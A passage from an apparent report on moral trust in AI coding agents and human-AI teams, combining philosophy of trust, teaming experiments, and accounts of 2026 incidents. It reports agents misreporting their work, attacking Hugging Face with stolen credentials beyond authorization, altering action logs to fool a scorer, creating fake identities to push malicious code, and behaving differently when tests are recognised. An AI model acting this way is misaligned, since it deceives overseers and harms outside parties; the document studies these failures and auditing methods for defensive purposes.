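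Philip Nickel's work on trust in technology has a similar limit. As Caltagirone and colleagues explain, Nickel distinguishes accounts that treat trust as a rational choice from accounts in which the trustor attributes motives to the trustee. Rational-choice trust extends readily to devices, but it resembles reliance. It is much less clear how a person could correctly attribute motives to a device.

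Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp try to explain how machines could have obligations without having minds. In Donati's summary, they define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil obligations that come from a thing's function. That function may come from the designer's intentions, or from the reliable performance that keeps the thing useful. Different systems therefore have different obligations. A credit-scoring system may have to explain to people why it refused them a mortgage, while a diagnostic system may not have to explain its decisions to patients who couldn't interpret the explanation.

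On Simion and Kelp's account, an agent whose job includes reporting test results has an obligation to report the failed test, and hiding it makes the agent less trustworthy. But a smoke alarm that stays silent during a fire has also failed in its function, and nobody would say that the alarm had wronged them. The account also appeals to designers' intentions, so if a vendor designed its agent to make results look good, the agent worked properly when it left out the failure. Simion and Kelp would have to appeal to the agent's usefulness instead, but a customer who never discovers the omission may find the agent just as useful.

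*Hybrid Trust*, a conference abstract, proposes an attitude midway between trust and reliance. It builds on Jonathan Tallant's definition, according to which I trust you to do something if I believe that you ought to do it and that you would do it if the occasion arose. "Ought" can express a moral duty, a practical requirement or a prediction, as in "the train ought to be here by nine". Each meaning gives a different kind of trust, and some kinds involve no moral obligation. *Hybrid Trust* argues that AI systems also have moral obligations in a sense, because developers are now working to build moral values into them. Trust in these systems can therefore be hybrid, partly moral and partly not.

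This describes the engineer's attitude rather well. He predicts that the agent will report failures, he knows that its job requires this, and he feels that it would be wrong of it not to. But it is doubtful that built-in values give the agent obligations. A car whose software enforces the speed limit embodies a rule that protects pedestrians, but the driver and the manufacturer have the duties to those pedestrians. If built-in values do not create obligations, hybrid trust consists of a prediction and a job requirement, without a moral part.

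Donati also places AI agents between people and objects, for a different reason. Our relationship with a driverless car has a moral dimension that our relationship with a bookshelf lacks, because the car may have to "choose" which pedestrian to hit, while a shelf that collapses only breaks some crockery. High stakes alone can't explain this difference, because a bridge that collapses may kill hundreds of people without betraying them. Donati considers a similar objection about landmines, and replies that an autonomous weapon, unlike a mine, assesses the situation and decides whether to attack. This ability to decide is a better ground for the distinction. An agent that omits one of 200 tests from its report has also, in some sense, made a selection. But a selection can have moral consequences for which the selector isn't answerable, so we still need to know whether an AI agent can be answerable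 for anything.

### Can an agent be bound by what it says?

A coding agent can write, "I will run every test and report every failure," and may then do so for months. If a developer points out that it skipped a slow test, it can apologise and include that test from then on. Someone who rejects the second premise can argue that an agent that behaves this way holds a commitment. Hawley says that a party is trustworthy in some respect if it behaves in accordance with its commitment, whatever its motive, so the agent doesn't need to care about the team to be trustworthy. She also allows that commitments can come with a role, which the agent has.

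The sceptic replies that behaving as if bound by a commitment is different from being bound. A promise gives the other person a claim against whoever made it. If a developer promises to test a change and doesn't, her colleagues can demand an explanation and expect her to make up for it, or they can release her from the promise. She owes them the work even if she doesn't intend to do it. A ticket machine that displays "Your ticket will print shortly" has made no promise, however reliably it prints tickets. The coding agent's wording is more flexible than the machine's, but the team has no more of a claim against the agent. It has nothing to compensate them with, and in its next session it may have no record of what it said.

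This reply seems right about commitments as they stand today. Good behaviour, however consistent, doesn't create an obligation, because an obligation concerns what a party owes, not what it tends to do. But the sceptic must then explain what makes people able to owe things, and behaviour can't settle that either. Fossa's explanation was that people choose their purposes, while machines receive theirs from designers. This works well for a thermostat but less well for an agent that deletes a failed test from its report, since its designers probably never gave it that aim. Still, having an aim that nobody assigned is not enough to make a party answerable, since a dog that steals a sausage has one too, and we don't think the dog has broken its word.

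The premise is less secure on Jones's later account, because responding to being counted on is closer to a pattern of behaviour. Suppose the engineer tells the agent that he will be asleep during the deployment and is depending on its report, and the agent then runs extra checks. To find out whether this was more than a reaction to a few words, researchers could vary how they tell the agent that someone depends on it, and see whether it still reports failures when leaving them out would make its work look better. If the agent passed, it would have something like the responsiveness Jones describes.

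A sceptic could answer that Jones also excludes indifference, and that the agent may be indifferent to the engineer however carefully it works. It is hard to establish whether it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes therapeutic trust. For example, parents leave a teenager in charge of the house, half expecting trouble, because they hope that being trusted will in time make the teenager more responsible. A lead who stops checking an agent's reports has no similar reason for hope, because the agent may never register that she has stopped unless someone tells it or retrains it.

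Wood is willing, with some awkwardness, to call a military system ethical if it shows restraint, but he doubts that an AI system could be sincere. Engineers can program it to show signs of sincerity, but people may see these as mere programming.

Sincerity is the quality most relevant to a false test report. The engineer might expect the agent's reports to match the test logs, including the logs nobody reads. This is a predictive expectation about honesty, and surprise checks can give him good evidence for it. He might also believe that the agent owes him an honest report. The sceptical argument applies only to this second, normative expectation. Even a convinced follower of Ryan can say that one agent is much more likely than another to give a false account of its work, and has good reason to want to know which.

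### Wood's handlers

If the agent owes the team nothing, perhaps the team should place its moral trust in a person. Wood suggests that this person might be the agent's handler. He argues that people who work with autonomous and opaque AI systems in areas such as war and medicine should see themselves as handlers instead of users, like soldiers who work with dogs.

A military dog is opaque to its handler and can act against the handler's wishes, yet soldiers trust such dogs with their lives. According to Wood, this trust comes from familiarity. A pet's owner may trust it more than an animal psychologist would, even though the psychologist knows more about why animals behave as they do. Training also affects how a dog carries out a command. Two Labradors may both fetch when told, but one trained for hunting runs straight over every obstacle, while one trained to guide a blind person first makes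 sure that its owner is safe. A handler who was there for the training knows which behavior to expect.

Wood therefore wants handlers to be involved at every stage of a system's development and use. During training, they should try to trick or break it to learn how it fails. When it is in use, they decide whether it is safe to "take off the leash", and they are responsible for what it then does. Afterwards, they help find out what went wrong. He thinks this closes the responsibility gap, in which an autonomous system causes harm and nobody seems answerable.

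Wood acknowledges that the comparison with dogs has limits. One faulty AI program can run on many machines at once, so its mistakes can spread in a way that a dog's can't. AI systems also err because of bad data, programming errors or enemy interference, rather than through fear or frenzy as dogs do. Soldiers' attachment to robots is another danger, because many military robots are meant to be expendable. Wood cites a news report of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a damaged robot.

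Wood's account naturally suggests that moral trust moves from the system to its handler, though he does not say so. If the handler decides when the agent may act, the rest of the team depends on her judgement and honesty. She can make promises and answer for them, so trust in her would meet the conditions set by Baier, Holton, Jones and Hawley.

In the software team, the lead would be the handler, since she grants permission to deploy, but she bought the agent ready-made. Wood says that buying a trained dog doesn't make it listen to you, and that the buyer of an AI system won't know which signs come before misbehaviour. Few customers of an AI company can sit in on the training, so the lead has the handler's responsibility without the experience that is supposed to justify it. The agent's false report also hides the warning sign from her, because she sees only a list of passed tests, whereas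 a dog handler can see that the dog is restless. She would have to test the agent herself, for example by planting faults and checking whether it reports them.

Wood's view is also in some tension with the sceptics'. He wants handlers to regard AI systems as collaborators, whether or not the systems are agents, because people who think of them as tools will be careless. Ryan's followers could reply that regarding the systems as collaborators will also make people careless, since they will believe whatever the systems tell them.

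### Relationships that run through the agent

A handler is only one of the people behind an agent. Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026), in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, write that relational accounts of ethics treat trust in AI as trust in the relationships that AI mediates. Someone who uses a system has indirect relationships with its developers, the organisation that deploys it and lawmakers, and these relationships carry duties of honesty and respect. If designers' choices encourage people to rely too much on a system, and this leads to deception, the designers share in the breach of honesty.

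Amugongo and colleagues argue mainly against the idea that trustworthiness is a property a system has once it meets a list of standards. They draw instead on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people become persons through their relationships with others. From it they derive four principles for building AI: communitarianism, respect for others, integrity and design publicity. Under these principles, developers should work with the affected communities over a long period, and record whom they consulted and how they took those people's values into account. They also argue that distrust may be a reasonable response for people who have experienced surveillance or discrimination, and not a failure for designers to correct.

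For the software team, this would mean the vendor asks operations engineers what a test report has to contain, and keeps asking as the agent changes. An engineer who has taken part in these discussions has better grounds for trusting the vendor than one who has only seen a certificate.

Most engineers will never meet anybody from the vendor, but Hawley's account suggests they can trust it even without a direct relationship, because she thinks we can trust people to keep commitments they made to somebody else. In her example, a parent trusts a daughter's friend to drive the daughter home from a party, relying on a promise the friend made to the daughter. Similarly, an engineer can trust the vendor to report honestly, as it promised his employer.

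It is harder to say who is answerable when many people are involved. Caltagirone and colleagues go further than Amugongo and colleagues and treat trust as a property of a whole network of people and artefacts, in which people still play a fundamental role. They think we can call the AI system itself trustworthy only by analogy. This fits the team's situation, since a sound report depends on the vendor, the lead and the test software as well as the agent. But a network can't explain itself or make amends. To establish who wronged the engineer, we still have to find the person in the network who had an obligation to him.

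### Who betrayed the software team?

When the agent hides the failed test, the positions locate the betrayal in different places.

| Position | Whom can the team morally trust? | Who betrayed whom? |
|---|---|---|
| Ryan's scepticism | Only people | The agent proved unreliable but betrayed nobody |
| Simion and Kelp | The agent, as far as it fulfils its function | The agent breached an obligation to report, though "betrayal" may be too strong a word |
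| Hybrid trust | The agent, in part | The agent failed the team in something it ought to have done |
| Handlers | The lead | The lead let the team down, if she should have seen the risk |
| Relational ethics | The people connected through the agent | The vendor betrayed the team, if its choices led to the deception |

The last two answers depend on what people knew. Suppose the vendor had seen the agent hide failures during in-house trials, but still told customers that the reports were complete. The vendor then betrayed the team, because it made a commitment and deceived them about it. Suppose instead that the vendor knew nothing, but the lead noticed that the report listed 199 tests instead of 200. She was in a hurry, so she forwarded it to the engineer and betrayed him by saying she had checked it. The agent did the same thing in both cases, which is good evidence that the betrayal lies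 in what the people did.

The relocating accounts are harder to defend if nobody knew and everybody took reasonable care. In that case, neither the vendor nor the lead betrayed the engineer, and it would be unfair to say that they let him down. But he still received a false report of the tests. A defender of hybrid trust can argue that the agent is the only one left that could have wronged him. Ryan would say that nobody wronged him, and that he found a serious fault in a machine he relied on.

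Ryan's answer seems the better one for an agent that can't be held to its word, but the fault is still serious. The engineer has lost his reason to expect accurate reports when nobody checks them, and the vendor and the lead now know about the problem. If they let the agent keep reporting unchecked and say nothing to him, the next false report will be their betrayal of him. He may still feel that the agent betrayed him. On Holton's account, his readiness to feel this way was part of trusting the agent, but the feeling doesn't show that the agent owed him the truth.

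## Moral trust in practice: what follows when an AI teammate cheats, deceives or oversteps

Even if an AI agent has no obligations to its team, people react when it behaves badly, and the team has to judge how likely it is to do so. Experiments have studied people's reactions, in one case with a person secretly playing the part of the machine. In August and September 2026, investigators and a developer gave a much clearer picture of how real agents behave, describing some that cheated, tried to deceive a stranger and misreported their own work.

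### How people react to an unethical teammate

Schelble, Lancaster and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of AI Teammate Ethicality on Trust Outcomes and Individual Performance*, built a simulated task for a team of two participants and a supposed AI, played by someone working with the researchers. In each of three missions, the supposed AI did something either ethical or unethical. After each mission, the researchers measured trust in both teammates through monitoring, confidence and fear. The unethical acts had a significant effect. Two of the findings, including one about individual performance, differed from earlier research in which the AI teammate had failed through incompetence. Studies of incompetent AI teammates therefore may not predict how people treat unethical ones.

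Schelble, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Ethical AI*, also tested whether trust could be repaired. They observed 40 teams, each with two participants and one autonomous teammate. In each of three missions, the teammate acted ethically or unethically, then either apologised or denied doing wrong. Teams with an unethical teammate trusted it less, and neither the apology nor the denial restored their trust. The teammate's ethics made no difference to the team's score.

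People may lose moral trust in a machine and still give it work. In *Exploring the Relationship Between Ethics and Trust in Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming*, Textor and colleagues (2022) interviewed focus groups after a team task with a simulated teammate that committed ethical violations and then apologised or denied them. The participants thought worse of the teammate and trusted it less, but said they could still trust it to perform tasks. This fits Malle and Ullman's distinction between moral and performance trust. The attitude makes sense only where people can see the result of the task. An agent asked to write a test report, for example, fails at the task itself if it lies in the report.

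Two studies compared robots' moral failures with their performance failures. *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes*, by Nagy, Khavas and colleagues, reports an online experiment in which people worked with a robot that repeatedly violated their trust. Moral violations damaged moral trust, and people's willingness to work with the robot again, more than performance failures did. In a laboratory study, *Would You Trust Me Now?*, Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf found that breaches of integrity lowered moral trust more, while failures of competence affected performance trust.

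None of these teammates was a working coding agent, and the missions were simulated. The experiments are good evidence that people distinguish a machine's wrongdoing from its mistakes. They are weaker evidence of how a developer would react to their own agent, because the developer would also have to consider what it would take to replace the agent.

### Apology, denial and compensation

Research on people suggests that the best response depends on the kind of failure. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the shadow of suspicion*, ran two studies of people accused of breaking someone's trust. Trust recovered better if the accused apologised when the failure was one of competence, and if they denied responsibility when it was one of integrity. *Denial outperforms apology*, a study of how organisations respond to accusations, explains that when someone is accused of abusing trust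 deliberately for personal gain, people seem inclined to give the accused the benefit of the doubt, but an apology removes that doubt.

In *Removing the shadow of suspicion*, a WashU news article, Kim's co-author Kurt Dirks says breaches of integrity are so hard to repair because people give the bad act more weight than any later show of repentance. This is partly reasonable, since dishonest people behave honestly most of the time, and a run of honest acts therefore does little to offset a lie. A single mistake is easier to excuse as a lapse in skill, because skilled people make mistakes too.

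In the experiments with machines, an apology for unethical conduct failed, as it tends to with people, but unlike with people, a denial did no better. Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf found that a robot's denial made people more uncomfortable than an apology or compensation did, whichever kind of failure it followed.

The difference may come from how certain the violation was, rather than from the teammate being a machine. Kim and colleagues studied alleged violations, and a denial can help only while people think it might be true. In the missions that Schelble and colleagues designed, the teammate really committed the act, so people had less reason to believe a denial. The same is true of a coding agent, which usually leaves logs of what it did. If the agent is guilty, its denial is also a further wrong, because it is a lie, so an engineer should not build it in even if it works.

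The apologies were also unlikely to work, because the unethical teammate apologised and then did something unethical in the next mission, and the robot in Nagy's study offended repeatedly too. Participants who ignored such apologies judged correctly. To find out whether an apology can help, researchers would have to test an agent that apologises once and then behaves well for weeks.

Nagy and colleagues compared apology, denial, explanation, compensation and silence. Compensation worked best, raising trust and the willingness to continue while reducing discomfort. A coding agent that has hidden a failed test has no money to offer, but it could rerun the tests behind all its earlier reports and publish every result. The team would then know how many of those reports were false, which they couldn't learn from an apology. It would be wise to have a different program rerun the tests.

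In 14 interviews for *The complex relationship of AI ethics and trust in human–AI teaming*, Lopez, Textor and colleagues (2023) asked pilots what would repair their trust after an AI teammate committed an ethical violation. The pilots wanted to understand how the teammate had processed the situation, though they doubted that they could, and they expected it to indicate that it was improving. They tended to see an AI teammate either as a child that can't bear moral responsibility or as a machine too complex to understand, and an apology from either would have little meaning.

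Some violations are not concealed. A robot that follows a community's norms will sometimes have to break one norm to keep another, and somebody will disapprove. *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* proposes that robots should then justify their choice, as people do. Suppose the coding agent takes the customer website offline, against the rule on working hours, because it has found a data leak. The lead may disagree, but she can assess the agent's reasons. Justification doesn't suit the case of the hidden test, because the agent concealed what it would have to justify.

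### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, which tests whether an agent can use a known software flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

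An accident in the test's design gave many of these agents tasks that nobody could solve. They looked for ways to cheat and soon worked out how to produce the hidden data without using the flaw. But in their written reasoning, they assumed that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the simple cheat would have worked. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

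The agents did not misunderstand their permissions when they attacked. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Several others asked whether the attack was ethical. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack joined in. One gave its reasons as "task impossible, peers doing it".

Ethical considerations sometimes restrained an agent, though METR found this rare. One agent called the attack malicious and stayed out of it. Another chose not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, but kept using stolen credentials. A third asked the other agents whether it should e-mail a researcher, through an account it had no right to use, to ask for access to a dataset. When one of them objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating people to get past security), the third agent dropped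 the idea.

No agent told a human. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts, the records of what each agent did and wrote, and found between three and six in which an agent considered it. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, or that they had no way to do it, though they did not look for one. Others posted their concerns on the message board. With these models under these conditions, the operations engineer would have been wrong to trust his agent to be honest unprompted. His team could at least give its agent a reporting channel and make reporting part of its job, which would remove two of the reasons agents gave for not reporting.

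The agents also tampered with the records of their own actions. In METR's data, at least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in doing this, and about 7% of the transcripts contained altered entries. All the alterations METR saw were small trials. The agents' reasoning was almost always about fooling the scorer, and only rarely about fooling people. This is somewhat reassuring about their aims, but an altered entry still misleads anyone who reads it. The clearest attempts to mislead people outside OpenAI were false labels, such as a malicious change described as a routine diagnostic.

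The agents were remarkably cooperative with each other. Some gave up their own chance of passing the test to gather information for the rest. METR used an AI model to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The model attributed an interest in the scorer to 97 and a wish to help or empower other agents to 21. A manager who sees agents share their work generously should not take this as a sign that they are honest with her.

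METR describes the investigation's limits at length. Two of its staff and one researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI defined the scope and could remove confidential information. The investigators could not run the main model involved, and they had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models. It also admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected its choice of wording, though it stands by its conclusions.

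In a comment on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a reader blamed OpenAI for these terms and asked for the kind of access and editorial independence that American transport accident investigators have. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR wants in future, including the ability to rerun the models, interview staff and search the training data. The restrictions weaken any account of why the agents behaved this way more than the account of what they did, since the investigators had over 70,000 messages and files to read.

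### Fake identities and a software maintainer

Shortly afterwards the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident of its own. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute was testing seven models on simulated computer networks, with open internet access and the developers' filters against cyber misuse switched off. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

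In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered adopting a new identity. The maintainer rejected the change, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

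| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the actions in these figures came from one sustained effort by a single agent. The runs also influenced one another, because one agent left accounts and instructions on the internet that later agents found and used. The figures therefore don't measure how often agents are dishonest, and AISI declines to estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

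Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. In some runs, a faulty instruction made the task look impossible to complete within its scope, much as in the ExploitGym test. But agents also overstepped in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly, so impossible tasks are only part of the explanation. AISI had not told the agents to avoid social engineering either, because it had not thought this necessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make them behave as people intend. A new colleague would not need that instruction, but this case shows that a team cannot always rely on an agent's sense of what is obviously wrong.

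### A shelved model, and what OpenAI says for its predecessor

The third disclosure came from a developer. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) reported that OpenAI had cancelled a release planned for October. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either scope or reporting. The software team's agent also misreported its work when it left a failed test out of its report.

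Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* explains that the model had become better at avoiding "model laziness", where a model stops before finishing the job. Jain said that it is hard to keep an agent within its scope while letting it push through obstacles. A missing permission is also an obstacle, and an agent that has learned to get past obstacles may treat it like a broken link.

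OpenAI's admission is more credible than most companies' statements about their own products, because the company had an interest in finding the opposite. Its favourable claims need more support. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes the model OpenAI did release as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. The evidence is a new set of evaluations and a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

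AISI's own tests of GPT-6 Astra seem to contradict this. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that others depend on, in 29.2% of simulated runs. The figure was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and zero for GPT-5.5 in a smaller set of tests. GPT-6 Astra sometimes continued after being told explicitly that anything not listed was out of scope, reasoning that the action was harmless or that nobody had forbidden it.

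Both sets of results could be right. AISI ran cyber scenarios without OpenAI's standard safeguards, while OpenAI drew on its own coding work. Completing an attack also takes skill, so a more capable model would complete more attacks even if it were no more inclined to start them. How often each model attempted an attack would be a fairer test of its inclinations. OpenAI's simulation is closer to the software team's work than AISI's scenarios, which ran under conditions few teams will use. But OpenAI is selling the model, while AISI has no commercial interest in the results.

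### What good behaviour in a test is worth

Eastern Eye also reports AISI's caveat that the model's awareness of being in a simulation may have influenced some of its behaviour. An agent might attack a simulated company because nothing real is at stake, which would make it look worse than it is. AISI has a similar doubt about its July incident, where the evidence is mixed on whether the agent thought its targets were fictional. An agent might also behave well because it has recognised the test, and the result would then be weak evidence of how it behaves at work.

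The Hugging Face incident gives some support to this second worry. The agents planned their actions around what they believed a checker could see, and took care with the actions they expected it to read. They were wrong about the checker, but an agent that was right could use the same strategy.

A simple calculation shows how much evidence a team can lose. Suppose the lead thinks there is a 20% chance that her agent is dishonest, by which she means that it falsifies one report in five when it sees no sign of a test. An honest agent never does. She plants faults in 20 pieces of work to see whether it reports them. If the dishonest agent recognises a share *d* of the tests and behaves well in those, it passes each test with probability

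1 − 0.2(1 − *d*)

Suppose the agent passes all 20 tests. Her remaining suspicion depends heavily on *d*.

| Share of tests the agent recognises | Chance that a dishonest agent passes all 20 | Lead's suspicion afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 12% | 3% |
| 90% | 67% | 14% |
| 100% | 100% | 20% |

If the agent recognises none of the tests, 20 clean results nearly settle the matter. If it recognises 90% of them, she needs about 220 clean results to be equally sure, and if it recognises them all, no number is enough. She usually doesn't know *d*, so she may learn less from a large suite of tests that look alike than from a few that look exactly like a normal working day.

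One way around this is to audit real work instead of planting faults. The lead could pick finished jobs at random and compare the agent's reports with logs on a machine the agent can't write to. Because she picks the jobs only after they are finished, the agent can't find clues while working about which ones she will audit. After 100 such audits without a false report, she could be fairly confident that fewer than about 3% of the agent's reports are false. She would have to start the count again after a major update.

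Random audits are limited too, because they cover only situations that come up, and much of the worst conduct in July came from agents with tasks that looked impossible. The lead would therefore want to see how her agent handles requests it can't fulfil. Some of these occur in ordinary work, such as a request to pass a test that no correct program could pass. If the agent regularly answers "I could not do this", that is evidence that it admits failure, which even a hundred successes would not provide.

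An agent that can work out that any job may be audited might be honest only for that reason. The lead can then rely on its reports while the audits continue, but she does not yet have grounds for moral trust, which concerns how the agent would behave if they stopped. An audit cannot show this directly. The best available substitute is evidence about why the agent reports failures, which for a language model comes largely from what it writes while it works.

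### When the reasoning becomes harder to read

Many current models write out a chain of thought, a text in which they work through a problem before acting. METR's most important findings about honesty depend on its access to these texts. From the actions alone, an investigator would have learned that agents broke into Hugging Face, but not that many of them had already noted that this was out of scope. The investigator might then have concluded that the agents had misunderstood their instructions, and recommended clearer ones.

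The same goes for the missing test in the software team's report. The agent might write in its reasoning that the failure would look bad, or that the test belonged to an old version of the program and no longer mattered. Either way, the engineer receives a report without the test. Only the first omission is a lie, and the team can fix the second with a better list of tests.

This evidence is reliable only if the model doesn't shape its reasoning for a reader. The agents in the Hugging Face incident altered records of their actions but showed no sign of trying to alter their reasoning. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on the chain of thought, though METR isn't sure. If a developer rewarded models for innocent-looking reasoning, the models could learn to write it without changing how they act.

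eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* discusses the released model's weaker monitorability, meaning that its reasoning gives an observer less to go on, and sets this against OpenAI's claim that it is the company's most aligned model to date. The article adds that written reasoning was never a complete picture of what happens inside a model. Even so, the loss affects how much the claim is worth. A model's reasoning is one of the few places where an evaluator might see that it has recognised a test. When the reasoning is harder to read, the evaluator has a less certain estimate of *d*, and the same clean results justify less confidence. OpenAI could make up for some of this by letting outsiders audit the model's reports on real work, where they can compare what it wrote with what it did.

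## How trust spreads between the members of a team

When the lead audits the agent's reports, her colleagues don't have to repeat the audit as long as they trust her. The operations engineer may never open the logs and still not worry about the agent, because he knows that she checks them. If she goes on leave for a month, he may start to worry even though the agent is working exactly as before. A questionnaire on his trust in the agent would show that it had fallen, but not why.

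### Individuals, pairs and the whole team

Ulfert, Georganta and colleagues (2024), in *Shaping a multidisciplinary understanding of team trust in human-AI teams*, searched for earlier work on trust in these teams as a whole. They found 186 articles, of which only four met their criteria. Most research was on how one person comes to trust one machine.

One proposal is that the members of a team form trust in each other member, in each pair of members, and in the team as a whole. Team trust is the members' shared view of the whole team, including its agents. Agents also have to trust others, since an agent may have to decide which person to ask for help. Members also form views about pairs they don't belong to, and these views affect how far they trust the team.

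The software team has four people and one agent, which makes ten pairs, six between people and four between a person and the agent. Trust can differ in each direction, so there are 20 one-way relations. If the team adds a second agent to review code, there are 15 pairs and 30 one-way relations. The table gives some examples.

| Trustor | Trustee | Level | What the trustor needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
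| Operations engineer | Coding agent | Individual | Will its deployment hold overnight? |
| Coding agent | First developer | Individual | Will he catch a fault in this change? |
| Coding agent | Review agent | Individual | Did it run the tests it lists? |
| Operations engineer | Lead and coding agent | Pair | Does she read its reports before she approves them? |
| Second developer | First developer and coding agent | Pair | Does he still check its work, or has he stopped? |
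| Lead | All six members | Team | Will somebody notice a bad change before the customers do? |

Nobody can calculate team trust by adding up each person's trust in the agent, because trust also exists at the level of pairs. Suppose the first developer reviews human code carefully but skims the agent's code because it is usually fine. The engineer may think well of both the developer and the agent and still have good reason to distrust their joint work. A weaker agent paired with a more suspicious reviewer might deserve more trust.

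An average trust rating can also hide disagreement. If all four people rate their trust in the agent at 0.6, they can probably agree on what it may do. If two rate it at 0.9 and two at 0.3, the average is the same, but half the team will give the agent work that the other half quietly redoes. Ulfert and colleagues write that members' abilities may add up, while differences in integrity or benevolence may reduce team trust. For example, a strong programmer can make up for a weak one, but having an honest colleague doesn't make a dishonest member's reports true.

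The framework's propositions cover how trust starts but not how it changes over time. The framework also defines trust in a party as a belief about that party's trustworthiness together with a belief about the trust relationship, which is awkward because the definition itself mentions trust. The second belief makes most sense as a belief about the state of the relationship, such as whether the other party trusts you back. Researchers would need to measure it separately to find out whether it adds anything to the first.

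### Teams of two and teams of three

Georganta and Ulfert (2024), in *Would you trust an AI team member?*, compared human-AI teams with all-human teams in two experiments, one with 247 teams of two and the other with 106 teams of three. Each team designed a fitness app for a fictional smartphone company, first for one group of customers and then for another, either students or people over 65. Each member had information that the others lacked, and the team had to share it by text chat to choose the right features.

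No AI took part in the experiments, and a participant played the AI software developer in the human-AI teams. All the software developers in both kinds of team first practised writing the way people might expect a chatbot to, which included sticking to facts and avoiding emotion. The experiments therefore tested what happens when people believe that a teammate is an AI, while the teammate's actual abilities stay roughly constant.

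The teammates rated their cognitive and affective trust in the software developer from 1 to 5.

| Team size | Type of trust | "AI" developer | Human developer | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Cognitive | 3.95 | 4.25 | below 0.005 |
| Two | Affective | 3.40 | 3.51 | 0.378 |
| Three | Cognitive | 3.93 | 3.95 | 0.869 |
| Three | Affective | 3.21 | 3.44 | 0.097 |

In teams of two, people had less confidence in the supposed AI's competence than in a human's, but felt about as warmly towards it. In the same researchers' study of an imagined data analyst, people thought the AI newcomer as competent as a human one but felt less warmly towards it, so neither gap seems to be a fixed feature of how people see AI teammates.

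People in teams of two identified less with their team when it included an "AI" (4.66 against 5.23 on a seven-point scale). Georganta and Ulfert suggest that it may be hard to feel part of a group whose only other member is a machine. In teams of three, neither identification nor team trust differed reliably between teams with and without an "AI". Whatever the team's make-up, members who trusted each other more also trusted the team more.

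The experiments don't establish that a second human makes an AI teammate easier to accept. They did not compare the two team sizes directly, and the second experiment had fewer than half as many teams as the first, so it was more likely to miss a real difference. The gap in affective trust was larger in the teams of three (0.23 points) than in the teams of two (0.11 points), though neither gap was statistically significant.

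The main result for teams of two is also fragile. Georganta and Ulfert predicted that people would see an AI as less trustworthy and therefore trust it less. Their statistical model supported this, but the 95% interval for the effect ran from −0.261 to −0.004, which barely excludes zero. The simple correlation between the type of team and perceived trustworthiness was only 0.01.

In teams of two, people who played the AI trusted their human partner less than other software developers did (3.57 against 3.85). Beliefs about machines can't explain this, because the partner was human in both cases. Dividing a team into two kinds of member may cause some of the loss of trust, whichever kind a person belongs to.

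### When a colleague vouches for the agent

A new developer who joins the software team without having seen the agent deploy anything must rely mostly on her colleagues' opinions of it, along with her own first impression. Ulfert and colleagues give the example of a nurse whose distrust of an AI team member may lower a doctor's trust in it. When they published their framework, little was known about how people judge a teammate from the trust or distrust others show towards it.

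A colleague's opinion of an agent is good evidence if he has seen it do similar work and would have noticed its mistakes. His behaviour is a less reliable guide. A newcomer who sees an operations engineer run the agent's script may think he trusts it, when he is running it because he has no other way to close a security hole.

Opinions can also multiply without any new evidence. Suppose one developer has watched 20 of the agent's changes, of which 18 worked. He shares his favourable opinion with the newcomer and with his three colleagues, who repeat it to her as their own. She treats the four opinions as four separate records, totalling 72 successes and 8 failures.

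The Beta model of trust, in which trust is α / (α + β), gives an estimate of the harm. If she starts with α = β = 1 and adds 1 to α for each success and 1 to β for each failure, her trust is 0.86 with the true record and only slightly higher, 0.89, with the inflated one. But if the agent's next five changes all fail, her trust falls to 0.70 with the true record and only to 0.84 with the inflated one. The repeated opinions have made her slow to learn. She could avoid this by asking each colleague what they have seen for themselves.

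Distrust that spreads this way may last longer than trust. A team that trusts the agent too much keeps using it and will probably encounter its mistakes eventually. But if members persuade each other to stop using the agent, they won't find out whether it was better than its reputation or has since improved.

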